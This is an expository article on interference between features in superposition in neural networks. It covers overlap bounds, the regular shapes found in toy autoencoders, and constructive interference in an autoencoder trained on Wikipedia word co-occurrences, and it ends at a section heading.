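# Structured and random interference between features in superposition

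## What interference is and why its structure matters for bounds

Each layer of a neural network passes the next a list of d numbers, its activations, which form a vector in d-dimensional space. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks often describe this vector as a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or mentioning a dog. Each feature has a value, which is zero when the property is absent, and a feature direction, which is a vector in the same space. When the feature is present, the network adds this direction, scaled by the feature's value, to the activations.

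In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be at right angles to one another, but a network may have use for far more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that stored n features in fewer than n dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which they called superposition. This is useful because many features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. For example, few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King. If only a small number k of the n features are active on an input, the overlap does limited harm. But reading one feature still picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps its own, and this effect is called interference, or crosstalk.

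The bounds we can prove for a network with features in superposition depend on how interference from different features adds up. The interference terms may behave like unrelated noise, or training may have arranged the feature directions so that the terms cancel or help the network.

### The readout formula

Three arrows of length 1, drawn from the same point on a sheet of paper and 120° apart, can represent three features in two dimensions (n = 3, d = 2). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, works through this example. The overlap of two feature directions is their inner product, which for arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so any two of these arrows have an overlap of −1/2.

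A feature's readout is the inner product of the activations with that feature's arrow. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, its readout is 1, and the other two are −1/2 when they should be 0. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, corrects both errors. If two features are active at value 1, each reads 1/2 instead of 1. If all three are active at equal strength, the arrows sum to zero. The activations are then the same as for an input with no active features, so no readout of any kind can distinguish the two inputs.

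In general, write wᵢ for the direction of feature i and xᵢ for its value. The linear part of the readout is

rᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ) xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ,

where the sum runs over every feature j other than i. The first term is the signal: the feature's own value times the squared length of its direction, which for directions of length 1 is just the value. The second term is the interference. Each other feature contributes its overlap with feature i times its own value, and since inactive features have value zero, at most k of the n − 1 contributions survive. A complete readout then adds a constant, the bias, and applies a nonlinearity such as the ReLU.

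### How small the overlaps can be

When n exceeds d some overlap is unavoidable, and for directions of length 1 there is an exact minimum. Square every overlap and add up the squares, counting each pair of features twice. The total is at least

n(n − d)/d.

Shi and colleagues derive the bound from the n-by-n table of all the inner products. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues sum to n. At most d eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in d dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least n²/d, with equality when the d eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal shows that the squared off-diagonal entries sum to at least n(n − d)/d.

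Dividing by the number of pairs and taking the square root gives the Welch bound, a lower limit of √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) on the largest overlap, ignoring sign. The three arrows meet both limits exactly. A set of directions meets the Welch bound only if all its overlaps have the same size and the directions cover the space evenly. *A Delsarte-Style Proof of the Bukh-Cox Bound* (2019) points out that such sets exist for some combinations of n and d and provably don't exist for others.

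In a layer with d = 1,024 and n = 10,000, the minimum total is about 87,700 and the Welch bound is about 0.030. A random code, in which each direction is drawn independently at random, has an expected total of about 97,600, only 11% above the minimum. An arranged code, one whose overlaps training has shaped to lower the loss, can therefore improve only slightly on a random one by this measure.

A better readout does not help much either. The tied readout above reuses the feature's own direction, while an untied readout uses a separate learned vector vᵢ, so its overlaps are vᵢ · wⱼ. In *Average Performance Analysis for Thresholding*, Schnass and Vandergheynst took 256 random directions in 128 dimensions and calculated the untied readout with the smallest total squared interference among those that pass the signal through at full strength. This readout is a rescaled pseudo-inverse of the matrix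 of directions. By their figures, it reduced the total from about 512 to about 258. The eigenvalue argument also applies to untied readouts that keep the signal at full strength, so their total cannot fall below n(n − d)/d, which is 256 at that size. With 10,000 features in 1,024 dimensions, untying the readout of a random code can therefore remove at most about a tenth of the total.

Shi and colleagues derive a larger improvement, a factor of n/d in squared error, when the directions cover the space evenly and the features vary independently. But in that case the best untied readout is the tied one multiplied by d/n, which shrinks the signal as much as the interference.

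The limits don't determine how the overlaps spread around their typical size. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) derived this spread for random directions in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*. In high dimensions the overlaps follow a nearly normal distribution with standard deviation about 1/√d, which is 1/32 in the example. Their formula for the extremes gives a largest overlap near 0.17 among the 50 million pairs, more than five times the typical size. Other codes have no such large overlaps. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, notes that for some dimensions one can combine many sets of mutually perpendicular directions so that no overlap exceeds 1/√d. Ten such sets in 1,024 dimensions would supply 10,240 directions with no overlap above 1/32, and the typical overlap would be about as large as in the random code.

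### How the overlaps combine

The limits also don't cover sums of overlaps. An input with k active features produces a sum of k overlaps, and its size depends on the signs and on which features occur together. This can be hard to see from a list of pairs. In the three-arrow picture, each overlap is a moderate −1/2, and the problem appears only when all three features are active. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue for this reason that we should study all the directions jointly, through the eigenvalues and eigenspaces of matrices built from the weights. They also distinguish incidental interference, where the network packs unrelated features into the same dimensions because they rarely occur together, from structural interference, where features share a subspace because they are related, as the days of the week are.

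In the simplest case, the overlaps act as independent noise. The active features have no systematic relationship to the feature being read, so positive and negative contributions mix at random and their sum grows like √k.

The contributions can also cancel more reliably than they would by chance. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that a small network trained on word occurrences placed the twelve months in a circle, with "Christmas" on the December side. If all the months are present, their contributions to the readout of "Christmas" cancel.

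When "December" is present, it raises the readout of "Christmas", which is usually right because the two words tend to occur together. This is constructive interference. As an extreme hypothetical, suppose two features always occur together with equal values and are represented by the same vector, with squared length 1/2. Each readout then gets half of the correct value from its own feature and half from the other. Without the interference, each readout would be only half the correct value.

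Finally, a nonlinear readout may remove the errors that overlaps cause. Elhage and colleagues showed that when a single feature is active, a ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias extends this to small positive interference by pushing it below zero first. Their networks used this by arranging features in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. However, the bias also lowers the readouts of features that are present. In a deeper network, a nonlinear step can also perform error correction by resetting slightly wrong values to clean ones before the next layer uses them.

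A single network can do several of these things at once. Prieto and colleagues describe networks in which the arrangement of directions makes much of the interference helpful, and a ReLU with a negative bias removes the harmful interference that remains.

The weights of a trained network are fixed numbers, so calling the overlaps random can only mean that they resemble a random draw in the respects that matter for a given calculation. A code may resemble a random one in some respects but not others. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note by Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), calls the weights that arise from overlap "essentially noise". But it also reports that these weights became more structured once training had converged, and that in networks whose features were very rarely active, the overlaps stayed below a ceiling, which a normal distribution does not have. Such a code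 could match a random one in the spread of its overlaps but differ in its largest overlaps, on which a worst-case bound depends. Shi and colleagues make a related point about recovering features, which is that randomness is one way for a code to get the properties that recovery needs, and a learned code may get them in another way.

### Sixteen active features out of ten thousand

When 16 features are active in the earlier random code with 10,000 features in 1,024 dimensions, each with value 1, an inactive feature's readout should be 0 but is a sum of 16 overlaps. If the choice of active features is independent of the overlaps, this sum behaves like a random walk of 16 steps of typical size 1/32, so its standard deviation is √16 × 1/32 = 0.125. An active feature's readout is centered on 1, with nearly the same standard deviation. If the sums are close to normal, a threshold of 0.6 correctly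 classifies all 10,000 features as active or inactive on about 98% of inputs.

If the 16 active features are the ones that overlap the absent feature most, the interference is large. Among 9,999 roughly normal overlaps, the top 16 average about 3.2 standard deviations, or 0.1 each, and sum to about 1.6. The absent feature then has a higher reading than a present one would on its own. To measure this worst case, Tropp defined cumulative coherence as the largest sum of absolute overlaps between any one direction and k others. A cruder bound multiplies k by the largest single overlap, which gives about 2.7 here. By the Welch bound, that product is at least 0.47 for any arrangement of 10,000 directions.

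Both 0.125 and 1.6 are correct, but they are easy to confuse. *Some costs of superposition*, a LessWrong post, used √(8 ln(n)/d) as the typical overlap, which is 0.27 in the example, and concluded that fewer than d/(8 ln(n)) features, or 13 here, can be active at once. A commenter replied that the typical overlap of random directions is 1/√d, which raises the limit to d, or 1,024. Even that limit is generous, since it only requires the noise to be smaller than the signal. The post's formula comes from a guarantee that covers every pair of features, so it gives a value close to the largest overlap.

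The smaller figure holds only if some part of the setup is random. *Random Superposition* (Edmonds, 2024), a rough note by a mathematician, states that if no overlap exceeds δ, the error never exceeds δk. The error is usually of the order of δ√k if either the inputs are random or the weights are drawn at random after the inputs are fixed. Schnass and Vandergheynst got the same kind of result for any directions and any set of active features, assuming only that the values have random signs. The number of active features that a simple thresholding method can handle then rises from the order of √d to nearly the order of d. Neither assumption is safe for a trained network. Training sets the weights in response to the data, so the overlaps may well depend on which features occur together, and an attacker who knows the weights can choose inputs that exploit them.

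### What a proof would have to say

A worst-case bound has to cover all of the roughly 5 × 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 16 active features out of 10,000. For the random code, it must therefore allow for interference of 1.6 on an absent feature. This exceeds the signal, so the bound cannot guarantee that the readout distinguishes present features from absent ones, even though a random input will essentially never come near the worst case. The ten perpendicular sets have about the same typical interference but would do much better in the worst case. Sixteen overlaps of at most 1/32 sum to at most 0.5 on an absent feature, while a present feature, with 15 others active, reads at least 0.53. A threshold between 0.5 and 0.53 would therefore be right on every input.

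A weaker goal is to prove that a network is right on most inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for small transformers, the type of network behind language models, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, but they still needed worst-case assumptions. Where a proof doesn't account for how small leftover errors combine, it must assume that they combine in the most damaging way. When Gross and colleagues assumed this across several matrices multiplied together, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the error itself, and the accuracy the proof could guarantee was trivial.

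Cancellation would make such a proof work if someone could state briefly why it happens. For the three arrows, the reason is a single equation, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0. For the random code, there may be no explanation shorter than the 50 million overlaps themselves. A proof that has to work through all of them, and then through how they combine in later layers, loses its advantage over running the network on every input and counting the mistakes. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common, and that many networks have no short description of why errors fail to compound. One can instead make an estimate by treating the overlaps as independent until someone finds a dependence between them. This gives 0.125 in one line, but it is not a proof, and an unnoticed dependence could make it wrong.

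## A small autoencoder that arranges its features in regular shapes

The best-known arranged codes are the ones that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy networks of 2022. Each network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after compressing it. The input x is a list of n feature values. A matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions w₁ to wₙ, turns this list into d activations, Wx, and the output is

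ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

This is the tied readout from the previous section, written for all features at once, with a learned bias for each. In the artificial training data, each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the other features. Training adjusted W and b to reduce the squared difference between output and input, with extra weight on the features the researchers designated as important. The researchers had also defined the features, so they could read every overlap directly from W, which nobody can do for a language model because its features are unknown.

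A version of the network without the ReLU kept the d most important features, at right angles to one another, and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, the result depended on how sparse the features were. In one example, Elhage and colleagues compressed five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, four of them formed two antipodal pairs, meaning the two features in each pair pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon.

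### Fractions of a dimension

For a larger test, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. They measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself with a quantity they called feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over every feature j, including i itself. A direction perpendicular to all the others has D = 1. In an antipodal pair of length-1 directions, each feature has an overlap of 1 with itself and −1 with its partner, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For three arrows 120° apart, D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The measured values clustered at a few such fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular shape.

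| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimension per feature | Overlaps between different features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.50 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | −0.81 and 0.31 |
| Square antiprism (two squares, one turned by 45°) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | −0.80 to 0.33 |

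The networks stayed near two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity, which may reflect a geometric limit. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can avoid positive overlaps with each other, and d perpendicular antipodal pairs reach that number. Denser shapes such as the pentagon have some positive overlaps, which a ReLU alone does not remove.

A single network could contain many of these shapes in separate, mutually perpendicular sets of dimensions, so that features in different shapes did not interfere. For example, five mutually repelling points on a sphere spread out most evenly as a triangle around the equator with a point at each pole. For five features arranged this way, Elhage and colleagues found D values of 2/3 and 1/2, as expected from a triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. If the five features shared the three dimensions equally, each would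 have D = 3/5.

The shapes also depended on how often features occurred. In a pentagon, making one feature more frequent pushed the other four away from it, which reduced the interference it received, while making it rarer drew them closer. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon abruptly collapsed into two antipodal pairs, and the network no longer represented the rare feature.

### Two features in one dimension, three in two

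Shi and colleagues work out the antipodal pair exactly for features that are independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The directions are +1 and −1, so the network has a single activation, x₁ − x₂. The readout of the first feature is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and that of the second is ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is present, its readout is 1 and the ReLU changes the other's from −1 to 0, so both are correct. If both are present, which happens with probability p², the activation is 0 and so are both readouts. Each readout is then off by 1, so the expected total error is 2p².

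The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always output 0 for the other, which has an expected error of p. If p is 0.05, the antipodal pair has an error of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for the alternative. The pair has the lower error whenever p is below 1/2. A fairer comparison uses the bias to output the dropped feature's average value instead of 0. This reduces the alternative's error to p − p², so the pair is better only when p is below 1/3.

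This advantage depends on the ReLU. Each feature contributes half the variance of x₁ − x₂, so the best linear readout explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. The ReLU readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is about 95% at p = 0.05.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) extend the comparison to networks of any size in *Emergent phases of superposition*. A network that stores d features in perpendicular directions and drops the others can add one more by placing it opposite an existing one. Storing the extra feature reduces the error by an amount proportional to p, while interference between the two features, which occurs only when both are active, increases it by an amount proportional to p². For rare, independent features, storing only d of them is therefore never the best solution.

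The triangle from the previous section works similarly. The ReLU readout exactly recovers any input with one active feature, whatever its value, but three equally active features produce the same activations as none. With two active features, the readout is inaccurate. For example, values of 1 and 0.4 give readings of 0.8 and −0.1 before the ReLU, which then sets the weaker feature to zero.

The two-feature errors come from the readout, since the activations still contain the right values. Adding the same amount to all three values does not change the activations, because the three arrows sum to zero. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with arrows for red, green and blue. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) has the same activations as a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3). If at most two features are active, the smallest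 of the three values must be 0, which removes the ambiguity. Subtracting the lowest reading from all three and multiplying by 2/3 then recovers every value. The network cannot do this because it applies a ReLU to each reading separately.

Any three directions in a plane satisfy some equation of this kind, so some inputs must share the same activations. If the directions were random, two of them might nearly coincide, and the readout would then confuse two common inputs, each with one active feature. Training instead led to confusion when all three features are active, which is the rarest combination, with probability p³. Elhage and colleagues point out that if features are equally important and sparse, the best combination for a network to leave unrepresented is the one with every feature active.

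### The bias and its cost

To explain why training prefers negative overlaps, Elhage and colleagues split the expected loss by the number of active features. When features are very rare, inputs with at most one active feature dominate. If no features are active, only positive biases can cause errors. If one is active, negative overlaps cause no error, but positive overlaps do unless a negative bias cancels them. The size of a negative overlap therefore matters only on the rarer inputs with more than one active feature.

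In the pentagon, a negative bias reduces interference but also lowers the active feature's reading. If one feature has value 1 and all directions have length 1, the readings are 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the two features on the far side. A bias of −0.31 would reduce the neighbors' readings to zero and the active feature's to 0.69. Longer directions can compensate, and Elhage and colleagues found that this is why their pentagons did not lie on the circle of radius 1. Reading a value of 1 correctly while keeping the neighbors at zero would require a squared length of about 1.45 and a bias of about −0.45. A value of 0.5 would then read as 0.28, and any value below 0.31 would read as zero. This would be harmless if features were always 0 or 1, but in these networks they took every value in between. The trained networks used only a slight negative bias.

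### Why the shapes depend on the loss

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied feature dimensionality under the name capacity and proved that the capacities of all features add up to at most d. A short proof uses the d-by-d matrix F = WWᵀ. The denominator of Dᵢ equals wᵢᵀFwᵢ, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Dᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ (if F has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse works too). Summing the right-hand side over all features gives the trace of F⁻¹F, which is d.

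The total reaches d only if every feature direction is an eigenvector of F. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular. Scherlis and colleagues proved that a network that uses its full capacity must therefore divide its features into perpendicular blocks, and that the directions within each block must cover its dimensions evenly. Ivanov and colleagues used the eigenspaces of F to classify the triangles, pentagons and antiprisms in the toy networks.

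This result does not say how large the blocks are. A triangle uses its full capacity, but so does a single irregular block of thousands of directions, provided that they cover the space evenly. Scherlis and colleagues found such large blocks in a different toy network. Its task was to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer neurons than features, where each neuron squares its input. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

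(κ − 1) Σ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features, counted in both orders. The kurtosis κ is the average fourth power of a feature's value, and sparse features have a high kurtosis. Features share dimensions in this network only if κ is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is active with probability p, and then uniformly distributed around zero, has κ = 9/(5p), so sharing requires p to be below 0.6. Above the threshold, the most important features may still get a dimension each and the least important none, while those in between share what remains.

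Squaring the overlaps removes their signs, so this loss does not favor negative overlaps. The loss is also the same whether a feature has one large overlap or many small ones with the same sum of squares. A set of antipodal pairs and an irregular code have the same loss if their features have the same lengths and capacities. In practice, training put all the features that shared dimensions into one large block.

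The activation function explains only part of the difference. When Scherlis and colleagues replaced the squaring in their network with a ReLU or a GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU, the pattern of capacities changed little. In the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, capacities stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of conditions. The autoencoder has to reproduce each feature separately, whereas the network of Scherlis and colleagues adds up its neurons' outputs before the loss compares the sum with the target. Small regular shapes therefore depend on the particular task, loss and readout, not just on capacity limits.

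### What one can prove about the shapes

When features form regular shapes, a short proof can show which inputs the autoencoder reconstructs exactly. Suppose 2,048 features form 1,024 antipodal pairs, each perpendicular to the others, with directions of length 1 and no bias. Only a feature's partner can interfere with it. If the partner is inactive, the feature's reading is correct. If the partner is active and the feature is not, the reading is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. The output is therefore exactly right on every input that does not activate both members of a pair, even if 1,000 features are active.

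If the features are independent and 16 are active on average, each is active with probability 1/128. The probability that both features are active in at least one of the 1,024 pairs is then at most 1,024 × (1/128)², or 6.25%, so the network is exactly right on at least 93.75% of inputs. The calculation requires no assumption about how errors combine. A random code of the same size would have small errors on almost every input.

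A worst-case bound in terms of k, the number of active features, is much weaker. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for features that are always 0 or 1. For each feature, the test adds the k largest positive overlaps to the magnitudes of the k − 1 most negative overlaps. A suitable bias lets the ReLU readout identify the active features on every input with at most k of them if and only if each feature's sum is less than the squared length of its direction. The positive overlaps determine how high an absent feature's readout can go, and the negative ones determine how far other features can lower a present feature's readout. The test only requires sorting each feature's overlaps, not checking every combination of active features.

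By this test, the tetrahedron works for up to three active features and the triangle for up to two, but the antipodal pair and the pentagon are safe only for one. Combining many copies of a shape in perpendicular dimensions doesn't change its limit. The 1,024 antipodal pairs are therefore guaranteed to work only for k = 1, while Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that for a random code the guaranteed number grows at least as fast as √(d/log n). Yet the pairs fail on only 1,024 of the roughly 2.1 million possible combinations of two features, and all 1,024 can be listed in advance. For the pairs, a bound based on which combinations fail is much more informative than one based only on the number of active features.

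### Larger networks

Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that they were partly specific to the toy model. Even in that model, they got the clean two-dimensional pictures only by training each network several times and keeping the run with the lowest loss.

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, trained similar autoencoders with up to 8,192 equally frequent features and an untied readout. In one network with 512 features, about 23 were active at a time. The weight from each feature to its own readout averaged 1.29, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across features. The biases were similarly uniform, at about −0.18, and the weights between different features looked like noise centered on zero.

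Cowsik and colleagues tested whether a few large weights dominated the interference. For each row, they divided the sum of the cubed weight sizes by the 3/2 power of the sum of the squared weights. This ratio is 1 for an antipodal pair, where a single overlap supplies all the interference, and about 0.71 for a triangle. In the trained networks, even the highest ratio among the rows fell towards zero as the number of features grew, so the interference on each readout approaches a normal distribution, unlike in the small shapes.

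Training had still reduced the total squared interference in these codes to about its minimum. Cowsik and colleagues constructed an artificial set of weights that also reaches this minimum, with an intricate repeating pattern that resembles a Persian rug. After they tuned the signal strength and the bias, its loss matched that of the trained networks, whose codes looked like noise. This showed that the finer details of the code did not matter. Regular patterns in the weights are therefore weak evidence that a network exploits them.

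Guo and colleagues reached a similar result with the original tied readout, 10,000 features and an average of 50 active at once. They calculated the loss by treating interference as normally distributed noise with the smallest variance that the Welch bound allows, and the calculated loss closely matched that of the trained networks. When the networks were wide enough to represent every feature, their loss was slightly lower than calculated, but the gap shrinks as the number of active features grows. They note that a normal distribution overestimates how much interference gets past the ReLU, so the trained codes may retain a little useful structure. They say the polytopes of earlier work occur in networks where both d and k are small.

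The evidence on language models is thin. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention a report that weight matrices in models such as GPT-2 somewhat resemble codes in which all overlaps have the same size. That would fit neither small separate shapes nor a random code. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes superposition in language models as a hypothesis. The features of real text are also correlated, and Elhage and colleagues found that correlations changed the arrangements even in their toy networks.

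## An autoencoder trained on real word co-occurrences

When Elhage and colleagues made some of their artificial features occur together, the networks gave the correlated features perpendicular directions if there was room. With less room, the networks placed these features close together, and with even less, they merged them into a single direction. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on word statistics from Wikipedia, which contain many correlations at once. Each feature was the presence of one word, so the researchers still knew what all the features were.

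The training data come from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The vocabulary is the 10,000 most frequent words left after removing prepositions and other very common words. Each sample represents a run of 20 lines or paragraphs as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, with a one for every word that appears in the run. There are about 1.6 million training samples and 180,000 validation samples. The hidden width d varies across networks, with values including 200, 800 and 1,000, while n stays fixed at 10,000. Some networks were trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step.

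### How interference can carry the signal

Prieto and colleagues explain constructive interference with a version of the network that has no ReLU. In this version, xᵢ is the value of feature i minus its average, and the bias can add the average back. P = WᵀW is the n-by-n table of overlaps, and C is the covariance matrix of the features. The signal in the readout of feature i is Pᵢᵢxᵢ, and the rest is interference.

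Suppose that the rank of C is at most d. All inputs then lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, even though each is a list of n numbers. The best linear autoencoder makes P an orthogonal projector, which moves any vector to the nearest point in a chosen d-dimensional subspace, here one that contains all the inputs. An input that is already in the subspace doesn't move, so Px = x and every readout is correct. For feature i, this means that Pᵢᵢxᵢ plus the interference equals xᵢ, so

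interference on feature i = (1 − Pᵢᵢ)xᵢ.

The interference is therefore a fixed share of the correct value on every input. Pᵢᵢ is the squared length of the feature's direction, so the shorter the direction, the more of the readout comes from other features.

For example, suppose the values of twelve features follow a cosine wave around the year, xⱼ = cos(30°·j − θ), and only the angle θ changes between inputs. These inputs have rank 2, so two dimensions are enough to reconstruct them exactly. The projector onto those two dimensions has entries Pᵢⱼ = cos(30°·(i − j))/6. One sixth of each feature's readout therefore comes from the feature itself, and five sixths comes from the other eleven.

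Real data rarely have such a low rank, but a few directions often contain most of the variance. The best linear autoencoder keeps the d directions with the most variance, as in principal component analysis (PCA). Its expected squared error is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues of C. If the features are independent and have equal variance, all n eigenvalues are the same, so the error is n − d times that variance. Shi and colleagues show that no linear readout can do better in that case, so the improvement comes entirely from the correlations.

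### Weight decay and narrow layers

A network that relies on the ReLU to filter interference needs directions of length about 1 to preserve the signal, so representing all n features requires squared weights that sum to about n. For the projector, the sum is the trace of P, which is d. With 10,000 words and a width of 200, the filtering solution would need a sum about 50 times as large as the projector's. Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay therefore favors the projector, especially when d is much smaller than n.

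The argument only works if the projector is reasonably accurate, which depends on the data. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied weight decay in a similar autoencoder whose features were independent. Stronger weight decay made the network represent fewer features. At high settings, the network kept only roughly the d most frequent ones, because without correlations it had no shared structure to use instead.

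Weight decay also makes the formula above less exact. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) proves that linear autoencoders with a penalty on squared weights learn the principal directions but shrink the signal along them. In the tied network, a penalty of γ times the sum of squared weights multiplies a component with variance λ by 1 − γ/(2λ), and removes it if λ is below γ/2. The network then preserves patterns that many words share better than those specific to a few.

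### Twelve artificial months

Prieto and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with twelve features arranged like the months. Each input starts from a random month, with a little noise. With their default settings, the feature for that month is active about 95% of the time, compared with 62% for a feature two months away and less than 0.1% for a feature six months away. About four features are active at a time.

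The linear autoencoder used PCA at every width, as expected. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder also arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in antipodal pairs instead, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension.

Six dimensions are just enough for six antipodal pairs. With these settings, two opposite months are both active on only about one input in 200, so sharing a dimension adds little error. Strong correlations are therefore not enough to make a network learn constructive interference, because filtering can be more accurate when there are enough dimensions. Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete mathematical account of when a network learns each solution.

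### Clusters, months and "Christmas"

In the networks trained on Wikipedia, words with related meanings had similar directions. At a width of 200, a two-dimensional map of the directions showed distinct clusters for verbs, names, sports and other categories. The clusters were weaker at a width of 800 but returned when the researchers added weight decay. This result matches the argument about weight norms, although the evidence is mostly visual. The researchers also found clusters with two other mapping methods and with a different collection of web text.

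A word could be in the right cluster even if the network reconstructed it poorly. The clusters were still visible among words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance. The network had learned which other words occur with these words but could not reliably detect whether these words were present.

The circle of months appeared in a network with 1,000 dimensions. PCA on the raw month data gave the same circle, because January occurs more often with February and December than with August. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives this shape for word embeddings, which are vectors learned from how often pairs of words occur together. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, the principal components are sine and cosine waves around the year. The pair with one cycle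 per year has the most variance and forms a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, such as those of musical chords.

Karkada and colleagues also removed all the data on how often months occur together. The months still formed a circle in 1,000-dimensional embeddings, because words such as "ski" and "beach" carried information about the season. The overlap between two words can therefore depend on how often each occurs with many other words, even if data on that pair is missing.

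In Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder, the vector for "summer" pointed towards those for the months it occurs with, as did the vector for "Christmas". When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its readout was about 0.2 instead of 1. Interference from other words in the same passage, including "December" and "day", could raise it. In 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas", the readout was closer to 1 with interference than without it.

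Rarer words depended even more on context. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members on their own, but it explained more than half of their variance in real passages. For "mbar", a unit of pressure, interference from words such as "barometric" improved the readout on every validation sample that contained it. But the same context words raise the readout when the target word is absent. The negative bias that suppresses these false positives makes the word harder for the network to read out in an unusual context.

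Prieto and colleagues distinguish linear superposition, where a linear readout can recover a feature to a chosen accuracy, from non-linear superposition, where only a non-linear readout can. The antipodal pair from the previous section is in non-linear superposition by any standard that requires a linear readout to explain more than half the variance. The months are in linear superposition, since a separately trained linear readout explained 98% of their variance even though no two months had perpendicular directions. This does not by itself show that the interference helps, because a separately trained readout can also subtract the effects of overlaps if the directions are linearly independent.

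At a width of 800, with a threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words counted as linear and 4,073 others as non-linear. Different groups of words also changed at different widths. As the width d increased, the months became nearly perpendicular to each other, while the first ten Roman numerals, which are less common, kept their ordered arrangement. A single estimate of interference for the whole layer would hide these differences.

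### Circles that do not come from co-occurrence

Some networks arrange numbers in a circle even when no two numbers tend to occur together. To explain this, Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is there, from value-coding features, which represent a quantity such as an angle or a coordinate. In the word autoencoder, "December" is a presence-coding feature, and its position on the circle of months comes from correlations and the limited width of the layer.

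The researchers trained one network to add whole numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, much like hours on a clock. The network represented each number by sines and cosines, which are useful for this task and place the numbers on circles. Another network learned to predict the compass direction from one US city to another. Linear readouts could recover the cities' coordinates from its activations, explaining 98% of the variance for cities not used to fit the readouts.

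The networks relied on these quantities. When the researchers kept only the directions that encoded coordinates and replaced the rest of each city's vector with its mean, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinates instead, it fell to 22%. In the addition network, accuracy fell from 100% to 94% in the first test and to 3% in the second.

In the addition network, two numbers with similar directions do not interfere with each other, because each input slot holds only one number. Their directions overlap because the numbers have similar sines and cosines. A circle in the weights is therefore not enough to identify constructive interference. One also has to check whether the features occur together in the data.

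### Why independence gives the wrong error

In the cosine example, treating the features as independent gives wrong estimates even if the overlaps and the variance v of each feature are known. The estimated variance of the interference on each feature is v times the sum of its squared overlaps with the others, or 5v/36. The true variance is 25v/36, five times as large, because the contributions from the other features always add up to five sixths of the correct value. The same assumption gives an expected squared readout error of 5v/6, but the true error is zero.

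The error can also be larger than we would expect under independence. Suppose ten words each have an overlap of 0.05 with "Christmas" and appear together in a passage that does not mention it. Their contributions add up to 0.5, whereas ten contributions with random signs would typically add up to about 0.16. Whether this causes a false positive depends on the bias.

For a linear readout, the means and covariances of the features are enough to calculate the expected squared error exactly. They also give an upper bound for the ReLU network, whose error is at most that of the same network without the ReLU. This is because word features are never negative, so replacing a negative readout with zero can only bring it closer to the correct value. The bound can be very loose when the ReLU removes most of the error, as it does in antipodal pairs.

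### Bounds when co-occurrences change

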